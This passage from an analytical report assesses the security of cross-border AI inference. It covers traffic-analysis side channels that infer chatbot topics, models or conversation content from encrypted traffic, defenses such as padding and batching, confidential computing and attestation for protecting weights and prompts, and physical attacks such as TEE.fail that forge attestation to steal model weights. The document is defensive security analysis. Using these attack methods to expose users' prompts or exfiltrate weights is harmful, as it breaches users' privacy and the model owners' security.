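Nearly half of the conversations in the experiment were about money laundering, whereas almost none on a real cable would be. A good score in the experiment therefore doesn't guarantee few false alarms in practice, because even a tiny false-alarm rate would produce many of them across a large number of innocent conversations.

Suppose there are 10,000 ordinary conversations for every sensitive one. A state would accept catching only 10 percent of the sensitive ones, but it wants 90 percent precision, meaning that nine out of ten conversations it flags are sensitive. For every 900,000 ordinary conversations there would be 90 sensitive ones, and the state would catch nine. It could then wrongly flag only one of the 900,000 ordinary conversations.

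In general, if r is the share of sensitive conversations caught and f is the rate of false alarms among ordinary ones,

precision = r / (r + 10,000 f).

With r at 0.1, a precision of 0.9 requires f to be about 1 in 900,000.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, at this ratio of 10,000 to one, an observer could reach 100 percent precision for 17 models while catching 5 to 20 percent of the sensitive conversations. But 11,716 background questions are far too few to establish a false alarm rate near 1 in 900,000. Even if the software had tested all of them without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,900 at 95 percent confidence, using the common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At that rate, 900,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 230 false alarms alongside the nine correct detections, for a precision of about 4 percent.

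The actual test was probably smaller, because training the software required some of the background questions. The paper doesn't give the number left for testing, but its results suggest about 2,343, a fifth of the total. For four models, it projects a precision of 2.3 percent when the software catches a tenth of the targets, which is what one false alarm among 2,343 questions would produce. A single false alarm may therefore account for the difference between a model at 100 percent and one at 2.3 percent.

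To show a false-alarm rate below 1 in 900,000, researchers would need about 2.7 million ordinary conversations with no false alarms. The largest set in the study had roughly 109,000, collected for one model. McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that their projections go well beyond the test data and advise interpreting them conservatively.

A state could still use the method despite its poor precision. At 4 percent precision, about one in 27 flagged conversations would be sensitive, compared with one in 10,000 conversations overall. An agency could watch for repeated flags from the same IP address, or use the flags to decide whose records to demand from the provider. A citizen who asked an innocent question might then come under investigation, a harm that laboratory scores don't measure.

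### Identifying models, tasks and occupations

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues published a public benchmark for traffic analysis of AI services in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They collected 60,000 interactions by sending each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times. They tested whether software could identify, from the encrypted traffic alone, which model had answered and which of six categories the prompt belonged to, such as summarization or writing code.

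The paper's summary reports 97.7 percent accuracy in identifying the model and 76.7 percent in identifying the prompt category. The detailed results are lower, at about 95.7 and 67.4 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both sets of figures are far above chance, which is 10 percent for the model and about 17 percent for the category.

Real surveillance would be harder in several ways. The researchers ran small models, of roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters, on their own server and recorded the traffic there, so it never crossed a congested international cable. The software also chose from a closed list of models, so it never had to recognize that a conversation came from a model outside the list, as an observer in Egypt would. Doubling the closed list to 20 models reduced accuracy only to about 92 percent.

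The results are also less revealing than they sound. The IP address or domain name often already identifies the AI service, and learning that a doctor wanted a summary reveals nothing about the patient. Identifying the model could matter more to the AI company, because an outsider might learn which weights are at a particular site.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and call on other software, leave more varied traces. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) correctly identified about 87 percent of the time which of 50 agents was running. They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. For 49 real participants, the correct occupational group out of 12 was among the software's top three guesses 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A state that monitored a building's traffic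 for months could therefore learn about the people inside without identifying any of the topics they discussed.

### NetEcho and the recovery of whole conversations

*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim, reporting a system that uses encrypted traffic to recover about 70 percent of the information in each conversation, including both the prompt and the answer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested it on medical and legal applications, some with defenses in place.

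A reconstruction counts as successful if it is at least 50 percent similar to the original, which is a generous threshold, and each experiment used 100 test conversations. The attacker had also used the same application beforehand and collected examples of its conversations. This is realistic for a public chatbot but harder to do with a hospital's internal system.

In the medical tests, much of the similarity between the reconstructions and the real prompts came from the prior examples. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the examples the system had looked up already scored 0.94 against the real prompts, and the final reconstructions scored between 0.94 and 0.96. The medical prompts followed a common structure, so any two were alike. A reconstruction could closely match the form of a discharge letter and still have the wrong diagnosis, which is the detail a spy would want.

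The tests on legal text are more worrying, because the looked-up answers matched about 42 percent of the real text, letter by letter, and the reconstructions matched between 49 and 94 percent. The best result came when the attacker had an identical copy of the model. Encrypted traffic can therefore reveal some of the actual wording under favorable conditions, especially in standard documents such as contracts. The experiments don't show that a transit state could read an arbitrary conversation between a doctor and a chatbot.

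### What padding, batching and decoy messages achieve

Providers can weaken traffic analysis without changing TLS. McDonald and Bar Or tested three measures on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was highly exposed and hard to protect.

| Measure | How it works | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% to 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends several tokens together, here five | 98.2% to 94.8% |
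| Decoy messages | Mixes false pieces among the real ones | 98.1% to 93.3% |

These small drops in the score can reflect a much larger drop in practical risk, because when sensitive conversations are rare, even a slight rise in false alarms sharply lowers an observer's precision. The researchers judged that padding probably removes the practical danger under current techniques, but warned that better methods could bring it back. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested. Adding decoy messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

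OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to do so, and several never replied. The Whisper Leak measurements all predate these fixes, so they don't describe how exposed those four companies' customers are now. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found full defenses in only one of the seven kinds of deployment they examined, and noted that developers who build on someone else's model often can't add padding themselves.

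For tasks like summarizing a letter, a hospital has the simpler option of turning off streaming, so that the whole answer arrives at once. The doctor waits a few seconds longer, and an observer sees the total length and the delay but not the sequence of pieces. If the provider also pads the answer to a standard size, the length reveals little. The observer can still see that the hospital contacted the service, and when.

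## How confidential computing protects weights and prompts in use

Encryption protects prompts in transit and model weights in storage, but a server abroad, such as one in Abu Dhabi, has to decrypt both before it can compute an answer. On an ordinary server, an administrator can then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and stops everyone and everything outside it, including the operator's staff and system software, from reading or changing what is inside.

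An AI company in another country can't see whether the isolation is switched on, so the chips provide evidence through a process called attestation. They produce a signed report of which hardware and software are running, and the owner of a secret can check the report before sending the secret.

For AI models, the TEE usually combines a protected virtual machine with a GPU running in a confidential mode. The virtual machine is a software-defined computer whose memory the main processor encrypts, using a feature called TDX on Intel chips and SEV on AMD chips.

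### How weights reach a protected machine

Suppose a US company wants to run its model on a server that a local firm operates in Abu Dhabi. The company encrypts the weights before sending them, but leaves the key with a key service in the United States. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out a procedure for this situation.

1. The operator starts the protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software can't obtain, and takes a fingerprint of the software it loads, known as a measurement.
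2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it measures that firmware and its own security settings.
3. A program inside the virtual machine asks the key service for the key to the weights. It sends the signed reports from the processor and the GPU. The GPU's signature traces back to a secret that Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It can pass the GPU's report to a checking service that Nvidia runs.
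5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. Otherwise it sends nothing, and the operator has only encrypted files.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory, passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link and begins to serve customers.

The check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. A virtual machine that restarts has to get the key again, and the company can refuse to release it after finding a flaw in the approved software or losing trust in the site. Refusing doesn't affect a machine that is already running.

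Under this arrangement, an Emirati order to the operator's staff would yield little, because the staff have neither the key nor a way to log in to the virtual machine. They can still switch the server off, which Nvidia's design doesn't protect against, so the model's owner could lose access to the site without the weights being exposed.

The procedure depends on someone checking the attestation reports. Nvidia's GPUs have a development mode for studying a program's performance, and according to Nvidia's release notes (2025), a GPU in this mode accepts work without waiting for attestation. If the company checks the report, the check will fail because the report shows that the GPU is in this mode.

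### How a prompt reaches the same machine

The hospital's prompt doesn't automatically get the same protection. An ordinary TLS connection ends at the provider's edge server, which decrypts the prompt before it reaches the protected machine. Nvidia's design doesn't cover network connections, and the company expects developers to secure them separately. To stay protected all the way, the prompt must be encrypted on the doctor's computer and decrypted only inside the virtual machine.

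1. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. It includes a fingerprint of the public key in its attestation report.
2. The hospital's software downloads the report, checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the software versions it has decided to accept.
3. It encrypts the discharge letter so that only the virtual machine can open it. The edge server and any other machines on the way forward the letter without being able to read it.
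4. The virtual machine decrypts the letter, the GPU computes a summary, and the virtual machine encrypts the answer for the hospital.
5. The virtual machine then deletes the letter or keeps a copy, depending on how its developers wrote the software.

Without the fingerprint in the report, a dishonest provider could show the hospital a genuine report and then give it a different key, one that lets the provider read the letter.

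A provider can truthfully advertise confidential computing even if it protects only its model weights this way and decrypts prompts on an ordinary server. A hospital that wants to protect its patients' data therefore has to ask where the provider decrypts prompts and whose software checks the attestation report.

### Why the same report means different things to different people

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software has a bug that sometimes shows one customer's prompt to another, the machine will still produce valid reports, because the buggy program is the approved one.

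This is a smaller problem for the owner of the weights, which wrote or chose the software and knows what it is supposed to do. The owner mainly needs evidence that the operator in Abu Dhabi hasn't replaced or altered the software. The owner also has to make sure the software never sends the weights out, but it can test that at home.

The hospital starts with much less information, because it receives only the fingerprint of a program it has never seen, which doesn't show whether the program stores or forwards prompts. The provider can address this by publishing the source code, so that outsiders can build the program and compare fingerprints, or by letting an auditor the hospital trusts inspect the code. AI companies may be reluctant to do either, because software that runs large models efficiently is valuable in its own right.

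The two parties may also want different things from the program. A protected machine could run software that keeps logs to detect abuse, as OpenAI does by default, and still pass attestation. A warrant could then require the provider to hand over the logs if it has the keys.

A court in the provider's home state might go further and order the company to record one doctor's future prompts. The company would have to write a new version of its software, with a new fingerprint. The hospital's software will refuse to connect if it accepts only versions that outsiders have examined, but it will send the prompts as usual if it accepts anything the company has signed. The same hardware can therefore give strong protection against the home state or almost none, depending on who decides which versions are acceptable.

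### What Hopper and Blackwell chips encrypt

Nvidia introduced its full confidential mode with the Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100 and H200, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes what each generation protects.

A GPU can't directly read the virtual machine's encrypted memory. The sender therefore encrypts the data again and puts it in a shared area that the operator's software can also see. The receiver then copies the data out and decrypts it. Blackwell chips can in principle encrypt the link itself, which is faster. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) noted that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used the shared area for both Blackwell and the previous generation.

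Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange data over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. Hopper doesn't encrypt this traffic when eight GPUs work together in protected mode, but Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs.

| Where the data is | Hopper H100 and H200 | Blackwell B200 and B300 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
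| Between GPUs over NVLink | Readable in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Has no NVLink |
| In the GPU's memory | Readable, but the chip blocks outside access | Probably the same as Hopper | Encrypted on the way to and from memory |
| Inside the GPU during computation | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's memory, which holds the weights, is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes weights and prompts there as encrypted. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that both GPU generations only control access to this memory and leave its contents readable. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also describes the memory as access-controlled.

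The Hopper H100 GPU computes on unencrypted data in its memory, and a hardware firewall keeps the operator's software out of that memory. Gu and colleagues reached the same conclusion by studying how the GPU's parts communicate.

The evidence on the B200 and B300 is weaker because none of these papers tested whether the GPUs' memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security, and Yin and Wang relied on the H100 study. The best clue is in Nvidia's 2025 release notes, which mention encrypted traffic between the GPU and its external memory for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200. A plausible reason is that the RTX card has separate memory chips on its circuit board, whereas the B200's memory sits in the same package as the GPU, where it is much harder to tap. Nvidia probably encrypts only memory outside the GPU package, but none of these documents establishes whether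 memory on the B200 or B300 is encrypted.

The distinction matters when an attacker can open up the hardware, and Nvidia says its confidential mode is not designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks. The firewall blocks access through an administrator's login either way.

Gu and colleagues found that, even with the data encrypted, the operator of an H100 server could see some unencrypted bookkeeping data about commands, and that the timing of some transfers varied with their size. These leaks don't directly expose weights or prompts. The researchers reported them to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data too.

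### Switches that customers cannot check

The NVLink connections between GPUs pass through switch chips. On an eight-GPU B300 server, the operator can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and rent the groups to different customers. Fabric Manager, a program that runs on the operator's side, sets up the switches so that GPUs can exchange data only within their own group.

Yin and Wang tested such a server in 2026 and found that customers couldn't attest this part of it. A customer can check the reports from the processor and the GPUs and see whether its connections are working, but not which version of Fabric Manager set up the switches, how the operator configured that program, or where the switches' routing tables send the data. An AI company therefore has to trust the operator in Abu Dhabi for this part of the machine.

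In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, traffic passing through the switches between GPUs is readable, though Nvidia says attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. A single customer has to take all eight GPUs, so no other customer's virtual machine shares the switches.

Yin and Wang didn't report anyone exploiting the gap. If Blackwell's NVLink encryption works as Nvidia describes, an operator who misdirected the traffic should receive only scrambled data. The main problem is therefore that customers can't verify Fabric Manager or the routing tables, which a company with very valuable weights may want to do. Yin and Wang suggest making this possible by running Fabric Manager in its own protected virtual machine and signing the routing tables.

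### How much speed the protection costs

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises inference at up to 98 percent of normal speed. The detailed results are for one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, on a B300 server. Throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The average loss across the 14 settings was about 3.9 percent, so 96 percent of normal speed is a fairer summary.

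Researchers outside Nvidia have found both smaller and much larger performance losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured the older H100 at ETH Zurich. Yin and Wang tested the B300, and Asad and Grunseid tested the B200.

| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, several batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
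| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, requests arriving at a limited rate | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, generating text | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Gemma-4-26B, generating text | 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34–39% |
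| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |

The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delay comes from communication, because the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds or so per command on a single B200. Each time a model generates the next token, the processor may send many commands, so

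extra time per token ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the inferred count is about 185 commands per token, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. Each token took about 4.5 milliseconds without protection, so protection made it take about 50% longer. A larger model, or one that handles more requests at once, takes longer over each token, so the same 2.2 milliseconds makes little difference.

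Software that waits less for the GPU, or bundles its commands, avoids much of the performance loss. Yin and Wang cut the loss for Qwen3.6-27B from about 21 to 9 percent in one series of tests by changing one scheduling setting. They also rewrote the program that loads weights onto the GPU, which reduced the loading time for GPT-OSS-120B on the protected B300 from 287 seconds to 8.4. Faster loading helps a company that has to restart a service quickly.

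When several GPUs share the work, encrypting NVLink traffic slows inference in a way that software can't fix, and short answers are affected most. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14 percent of its performance when answers were 256 tokens long. The hospital's 300-token summary is close to that case. A doctor would barely notice the delay, whereas the same summary could take hours with homomorphic encryption.

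Yin, Wang, Asad and Grunseid all work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have a stake in the results, but they published unfavorable findings as well as favorable ones. Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of small differences. Together, the measurements support an estimated performance loss of a few percent for a large model on well-tuned software, but a provider that turns the protection on without tuning its software could lose a third of its capacity.

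### Apple's and Google's private cloud services

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It first ran the service on servers with Apple's own chips. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's software appears in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The company designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and gave its staff no way to log in remotely.

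This design addresses the hospital's problem directly, because outsiders can examine the program behind the fingerprint.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own accelerators, and the user's device verifies the servers before sending data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found, among other things, a timing leak in the part that hides users' IP addresses, which under some conditions could have helped someone identify a user. Google considered the risk low.

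In both services, one company writes the software and controls the servers. The protection mainly shields users from the company's own staff and anyone who can give them orders. A US AI company that rents servers in Abu Dhabi also needs to protect its weights from an operator it doesn't control.

### Anthropic's design and models on customers' machines

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference. Prompts stay encrypted until they reach a small loader program in a protected virtual machine. The loader decrypts them and passes them to the accelerator, and runs only inference software that Anthropic's build system has signed. The design can protect weights in the same way. Anthropic presented it as research rather than a service customers could order.

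The signature rule suits Anthropic better than a customer such as a hospital. It stops an intruder or a single employee from running altered software, but Anthropic can sign a new version at any time. The customer would need some way to inspect those versions to get the kind of assurance Apple offers.

Confidential computing also lets an AI company send a proprietary model to a customer's own machines. Nvidia has published a reference architecture for this, which uses components from Canonical and the security company Fortanix. The weights arrive encrypted, and the AI company's key service releases the decryption key only after attestation. The customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the system may log.

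For the German hospital, this would reverse the usual arrangement, because the AI company would send its weights to the hospital instead of receiving the hospital's prompts. The company would never receive the discharge letters, so it would have none to hand over under an American warrant. The hospital might not know what the company's software does, but it could block all the machine's outside connections except those needed to fetch keys. The hospital would still depend on the company and the company's home state, since a sanctions order could stop the company from releasing the key after the next restart.

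### Accelerators without support

Nvidia's A100 and older GPUs lack the full confidential mode, and AMD released its MI300X in 2023 without a comparable one. Amazon's Trainium chips rely instead on Nitro, a system that AWS builds into its servers to keep its own staff out, so customers must trust AWS's hardware rather than a TEE in the accelerator. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs, so its design allows for accelerators with no confidential mode. On those accelerators, the protected virtual machine guards the data only until it hands the data to the chip.

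Some of Nvidia's newest systems don't meet the stated requirements for confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell requires an Intel or AMD processor with the right security features, but Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which fill whole racks and run many of the largest models, use its own Grace processors. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across an entire rack for the next generation, Vera Rubin.

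OpenAI's partners announced in 2025 that the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi would use GB300 systems. Under Nvidia's 2025 requirements, the confidential mode described here could not give those machines the hardware-backed security that OpenAI has promised.

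## Confidential computing when the host controls the building

Even where servers fully support confidential computing, a host state has an advantage over a distant hacker, because its officials can enter the building. Nvidia did not design its confidential mode to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and Intel and AMD make similar exceptions for their processors. A company that runs its model abroad therefore faces the following argument:

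1. Companies buy confidential computing to protect weights and prompts from whoever operates the machine.
2. The chip makers don't promise to stop someone who tampers with the hardware while it is running.
3. A host state, or an operator acting on its orders, can get that kind of access.
4. So a company can't rely on confidential computing alone against a hostile host state.

The premises are broadly true, but the first depends on what "operator" means and the third on who runs the site.

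### What the chip makers promise

A threat model lists the attackers and attacks a product should withstand. Intel (2026) describes TDX, its protection for virtual machines, as a defense against the host's system software and the cloud administrator. That description covers an administrator, who works through software, but not a technician who opens the server.

AMD makes much the same distinction. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's model assumes the company running the system software is hostile, but that whoever physically hosts the machine will not tamper with it. In today's clouds, these are usually the same company.

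Intel and AMD exclude active tampering with a running machine, but not every physical attack. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that memory encryption is supposed to defeat someone who removes the memory and tries to read it later.

In June 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) warned that users of secure enclaves must trust the place where the machine stands. The security expert Schneier (2025) discussed later attacks in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* and objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The published threat models don't support him, but he is right about why many customers want the technology. An AI company that puts its weights in someone else's building in Abu Dhabi is trying to avoid trusting the people there.

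### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, two research teams showed that physical attacks on these protections are cheap. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM. A team mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap and then TEE.fail, which extended the attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory.

| Finding | Affected protections | Reported equipment cost | What the researchers gained |
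|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon chips, and AMD SEV-SNP, both with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected data, and the ability to interfere with it |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon chips with DDR4 memory | About $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 chips, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 chips, all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program inside an AMD virtual machine |

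SGX is an older Intel feature that protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. It still matters for AI servers because Intel uses SGX programs to sign the attestation reports of TDX virtual machines.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The lower price matters most for criminals and dishonest employees, since a government could have afforded the older equipment. For a company worried about a host state, the more important result is that the attack worked on Intel machines that attestation rated as fully up to date.

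The team also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no hardware protection, without having to break into the GPU. Nvidia's system relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Once the researchers could forge that machine's reports, they could present a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because a physical attack may leave little evidence. KU Leuven's researchers warned that someone could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and named data center maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible ways to gain access to the hardware.

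According to an account that Schneier quotes, TEE.fail requires control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. The site's operator has both, but a cleaner or burglar normally wouldn't control the operating system. A host state that can give the operator orders is therefore much better placed to carry out the attack than a foreign spy. The third premise is weaker when an American cloud company runs the site with its own staff, because the state would have to coerce or deceive them.

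### Why one leaked key can expose a model everywhere

An attacker who has taken the signing key from one genuine Intel machine can produce a valid attestation report for a computer with no protection. The AI company's key service would accept the report and send the key that decrypts the weights, so the attacker could read them.

If the company runs the same model in Virginia and Abu Dhabi, someone with a forged attestation report can steal it without touching the machines in Virginia. Similarly, the German hospital's software might encrypt a discharge letter for a machine that only appears to be protected, and the operator could then read the letter.

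A leaked Intel key lets an attacker impersonate only the processor it came from, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that processor. Intel can revoke the certificate, and the AI company can refuse processors it doesn't know. But revocation works only after someone discovers the leak, and a list of known processors doesn't help if the stolen key comes from one of them.

TEE.fail did not expose AMD's own attestation keys, but those keys are vulnerable on Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret used to derive a Milan chip's attestation keys. Attackers with that secret can forge attestation reports without opening the server, so a company with valuable weights should avoid relying on Milan chips.

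### The chip makers' responses

AMD declined to mitigate either of the 2025 attacks that affected its chips. *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD's advisory on Battering RAM, places the attack outside the company's published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not mitigating TEE.fail.

Intel took a similar position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which states that the new research doesn't change the company's view that such attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, after WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in secure physical environments and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security.

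Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not replace the memory encryption built into current processors. Earlier PC chips used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version uses weaker encryption so that it can protect up to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Chip makers sometimes fix attacks that they exclude from their threat models. AMD's August advisory, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), describes another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run code on the small security processor that manages the encryption keys. AMD called this attack out of scope too, but still released fixes for several generations of server chips. After BadRAM, an earlier physical attack, AMD added a startup check whose result appears in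 the attestation report. Customers may therefore get a fix if firmware can provide one, but AMD doesn't promise it.

Some Intel chips have an optional mode that detects changes to data in memory. This mode helps against tampering but doesn't stop an attacker who only reads the data.

Vendors respond differently to attacks inside their threat model. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious host read protected AMD virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD treated it as an ordinary vulnerability and issued patches for three processor generations, according to Tom's Hardware. The researchers had reported it in August 2025, so for about eight months the public didn't know that hosts could defeat the protection.

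### Guards, staff and inspections

Intel's advice leaves the problem to the people who guard the building. Large cloud companies guard theirs well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. These measures would make it very hard for an outsider to reach a server there.

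Guards offer less protection against the state that licenses them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) argues that nobody with an incentive to cheat should have physical access to the machine, and recommends a neutral host such as a cloud provider. If the UAE wanted the weights, neither its government nor the state-backed company G42 would be a neutral host.

An AI company can replace the operator's guards and technicians with its own, and keep its servers in a separate locked area like the "vault within a vault" that Microsoft considered. The host could no longer quietly instruct a local technician. It would have to recruit one of the company's employees or use force, and either would be more likely to be discovered. But the employees need visas and must obey local law, and a hostile host can expel or arrest them.

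Cameras, seals and sensors can show that someone opened a machine. They have to monitor the room and the rack, because the server may show no sign of an attack. The company also needs to store copies of the recordings abroad, where the host can't alter them. Inspectors can check the seals, but they need the host's permission to enter the country and the building.

If the host refuses an inspection or cuts the camera feed, the company can't establish what happened, but it gets a warning and can stop sending new models to the site.

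### Accepting only known machines

Ordinary attestation shows what a machine is running but not where it is. Someone who owns a vulnerable server can therefore pass it off as one in a guarded data center. In several schemes meant to prevent this, an organization vouches for particular machines.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Protections covered |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD issues a key tied to a registered cloud provider | AMD SEV-SNP |
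| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) | The owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager | Intel SGX and TDX |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization, for machines it manages | Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, using a separate security module | Intel TDX in the prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Independent members who inspect machines and vote | Chips with unique identifiers |

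In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organization signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it manages. When a customer receives an attestation report, the customer's software compares the processor number in the report with the one in the certificate and rejects the machine if they differ. The check added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

The company's list of approved processors prevents a spy from buying a used server, extracting its key and using that key to obtain the weights. The attacker has to reach a machine on the list, probably in a building that someone is watching.

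A host state may already have physical access to the data center. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. Rezabek and colleagues, who designed Data Center Execution Assurance, assume that the data center is a disinterested party with more to lose from a damaged reputation than it could gain from an attack. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company with thousands of customers, but much less reliable for a government that puts intelligence ahead of revenue. If the UAE attacked an approved server in Abu Dhabi, the location check would still pass because the server would be where it was supposed to be.

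If the local operator signs the machines' certificates, the host can order it to certify an extra machine. An AI company that signs the certificates itself from the United States avoids this and can revoke one after a seizure.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft, sets a default lifetime of five years for an ownership endorsement but advises issuers to keep lifetimes short. Under the default, a server that changes hands within a year of being endorsed could appear to belong to its old owner for at least four more years, unless that owner revokes the endorsement and customers check for revocations.

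### Covert attacks and open seizures

Confidential computing works better against an open seizure than against a covert attack. If soldiers enter the building and the servers lose power, the decrypted weights disappear from memory and only encrypted files remain. The company's key service can then refuse every key request from the site. To obtain the weights, the soldiers would have to keep the machines running and attack them before the company could shut them down, or already have a way to read the weights.

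In a covert attack, the company doesn't know to cut off the site. It may keep sending new models there for years, and the host could copy each one. This makes secrecy valuable to the host, but a secret operation needs equipment, access and people who stay silent.

The Ritual engineer's essay makes a similar point about large cloud companies and quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who sees the purpose of confidential computing as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A host state could order an administrator to log in to an ordinary server and copy the weights, but with confidential computing it needs a physical operation or an unpatched flaw. This is a substantial improvement, even if it falls short of the protection customers often expect.

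Fear of losing American chips might deter the UAE from such an operation. But a government already at war with the company's home state, or under heavy sanctions, would have less to lose and might not try to hide the attack.

### The power switch

No chip can keep a service running if the host wants to stop it. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD does not try to guarantee availability in its design, because nobody can enforce it "against an adversary who controls the power switch". The host can also slow the service by giving it too little memory or processor time, without reading any protected data. The provider can move the hospital's requests to another site, but only if it keeps another copy of the weights there.

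### Trust in the chip maker and its government

Customers who stop trusting the data center's administrators have to trust the chip maker instead. With AMD, they have to trust that the company put no back door in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and writes firmware without exploitable flaws. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties "for concentrated trust in one". Customers using an AI server with Nvidia GPUs usually have to trust two chip makers, because the processor comes from Intel or AMD.

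All three companies are American, so the US government might order one of them to help. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a national security letter, a demand that usually comes with a gag order, could force Intel or AMD to hand over the keys behind individual chips. The essay calls this speculative. The government would probably need another legal power, because the law limits national security letters to certain kinds of records, such as subscriber and billing details.

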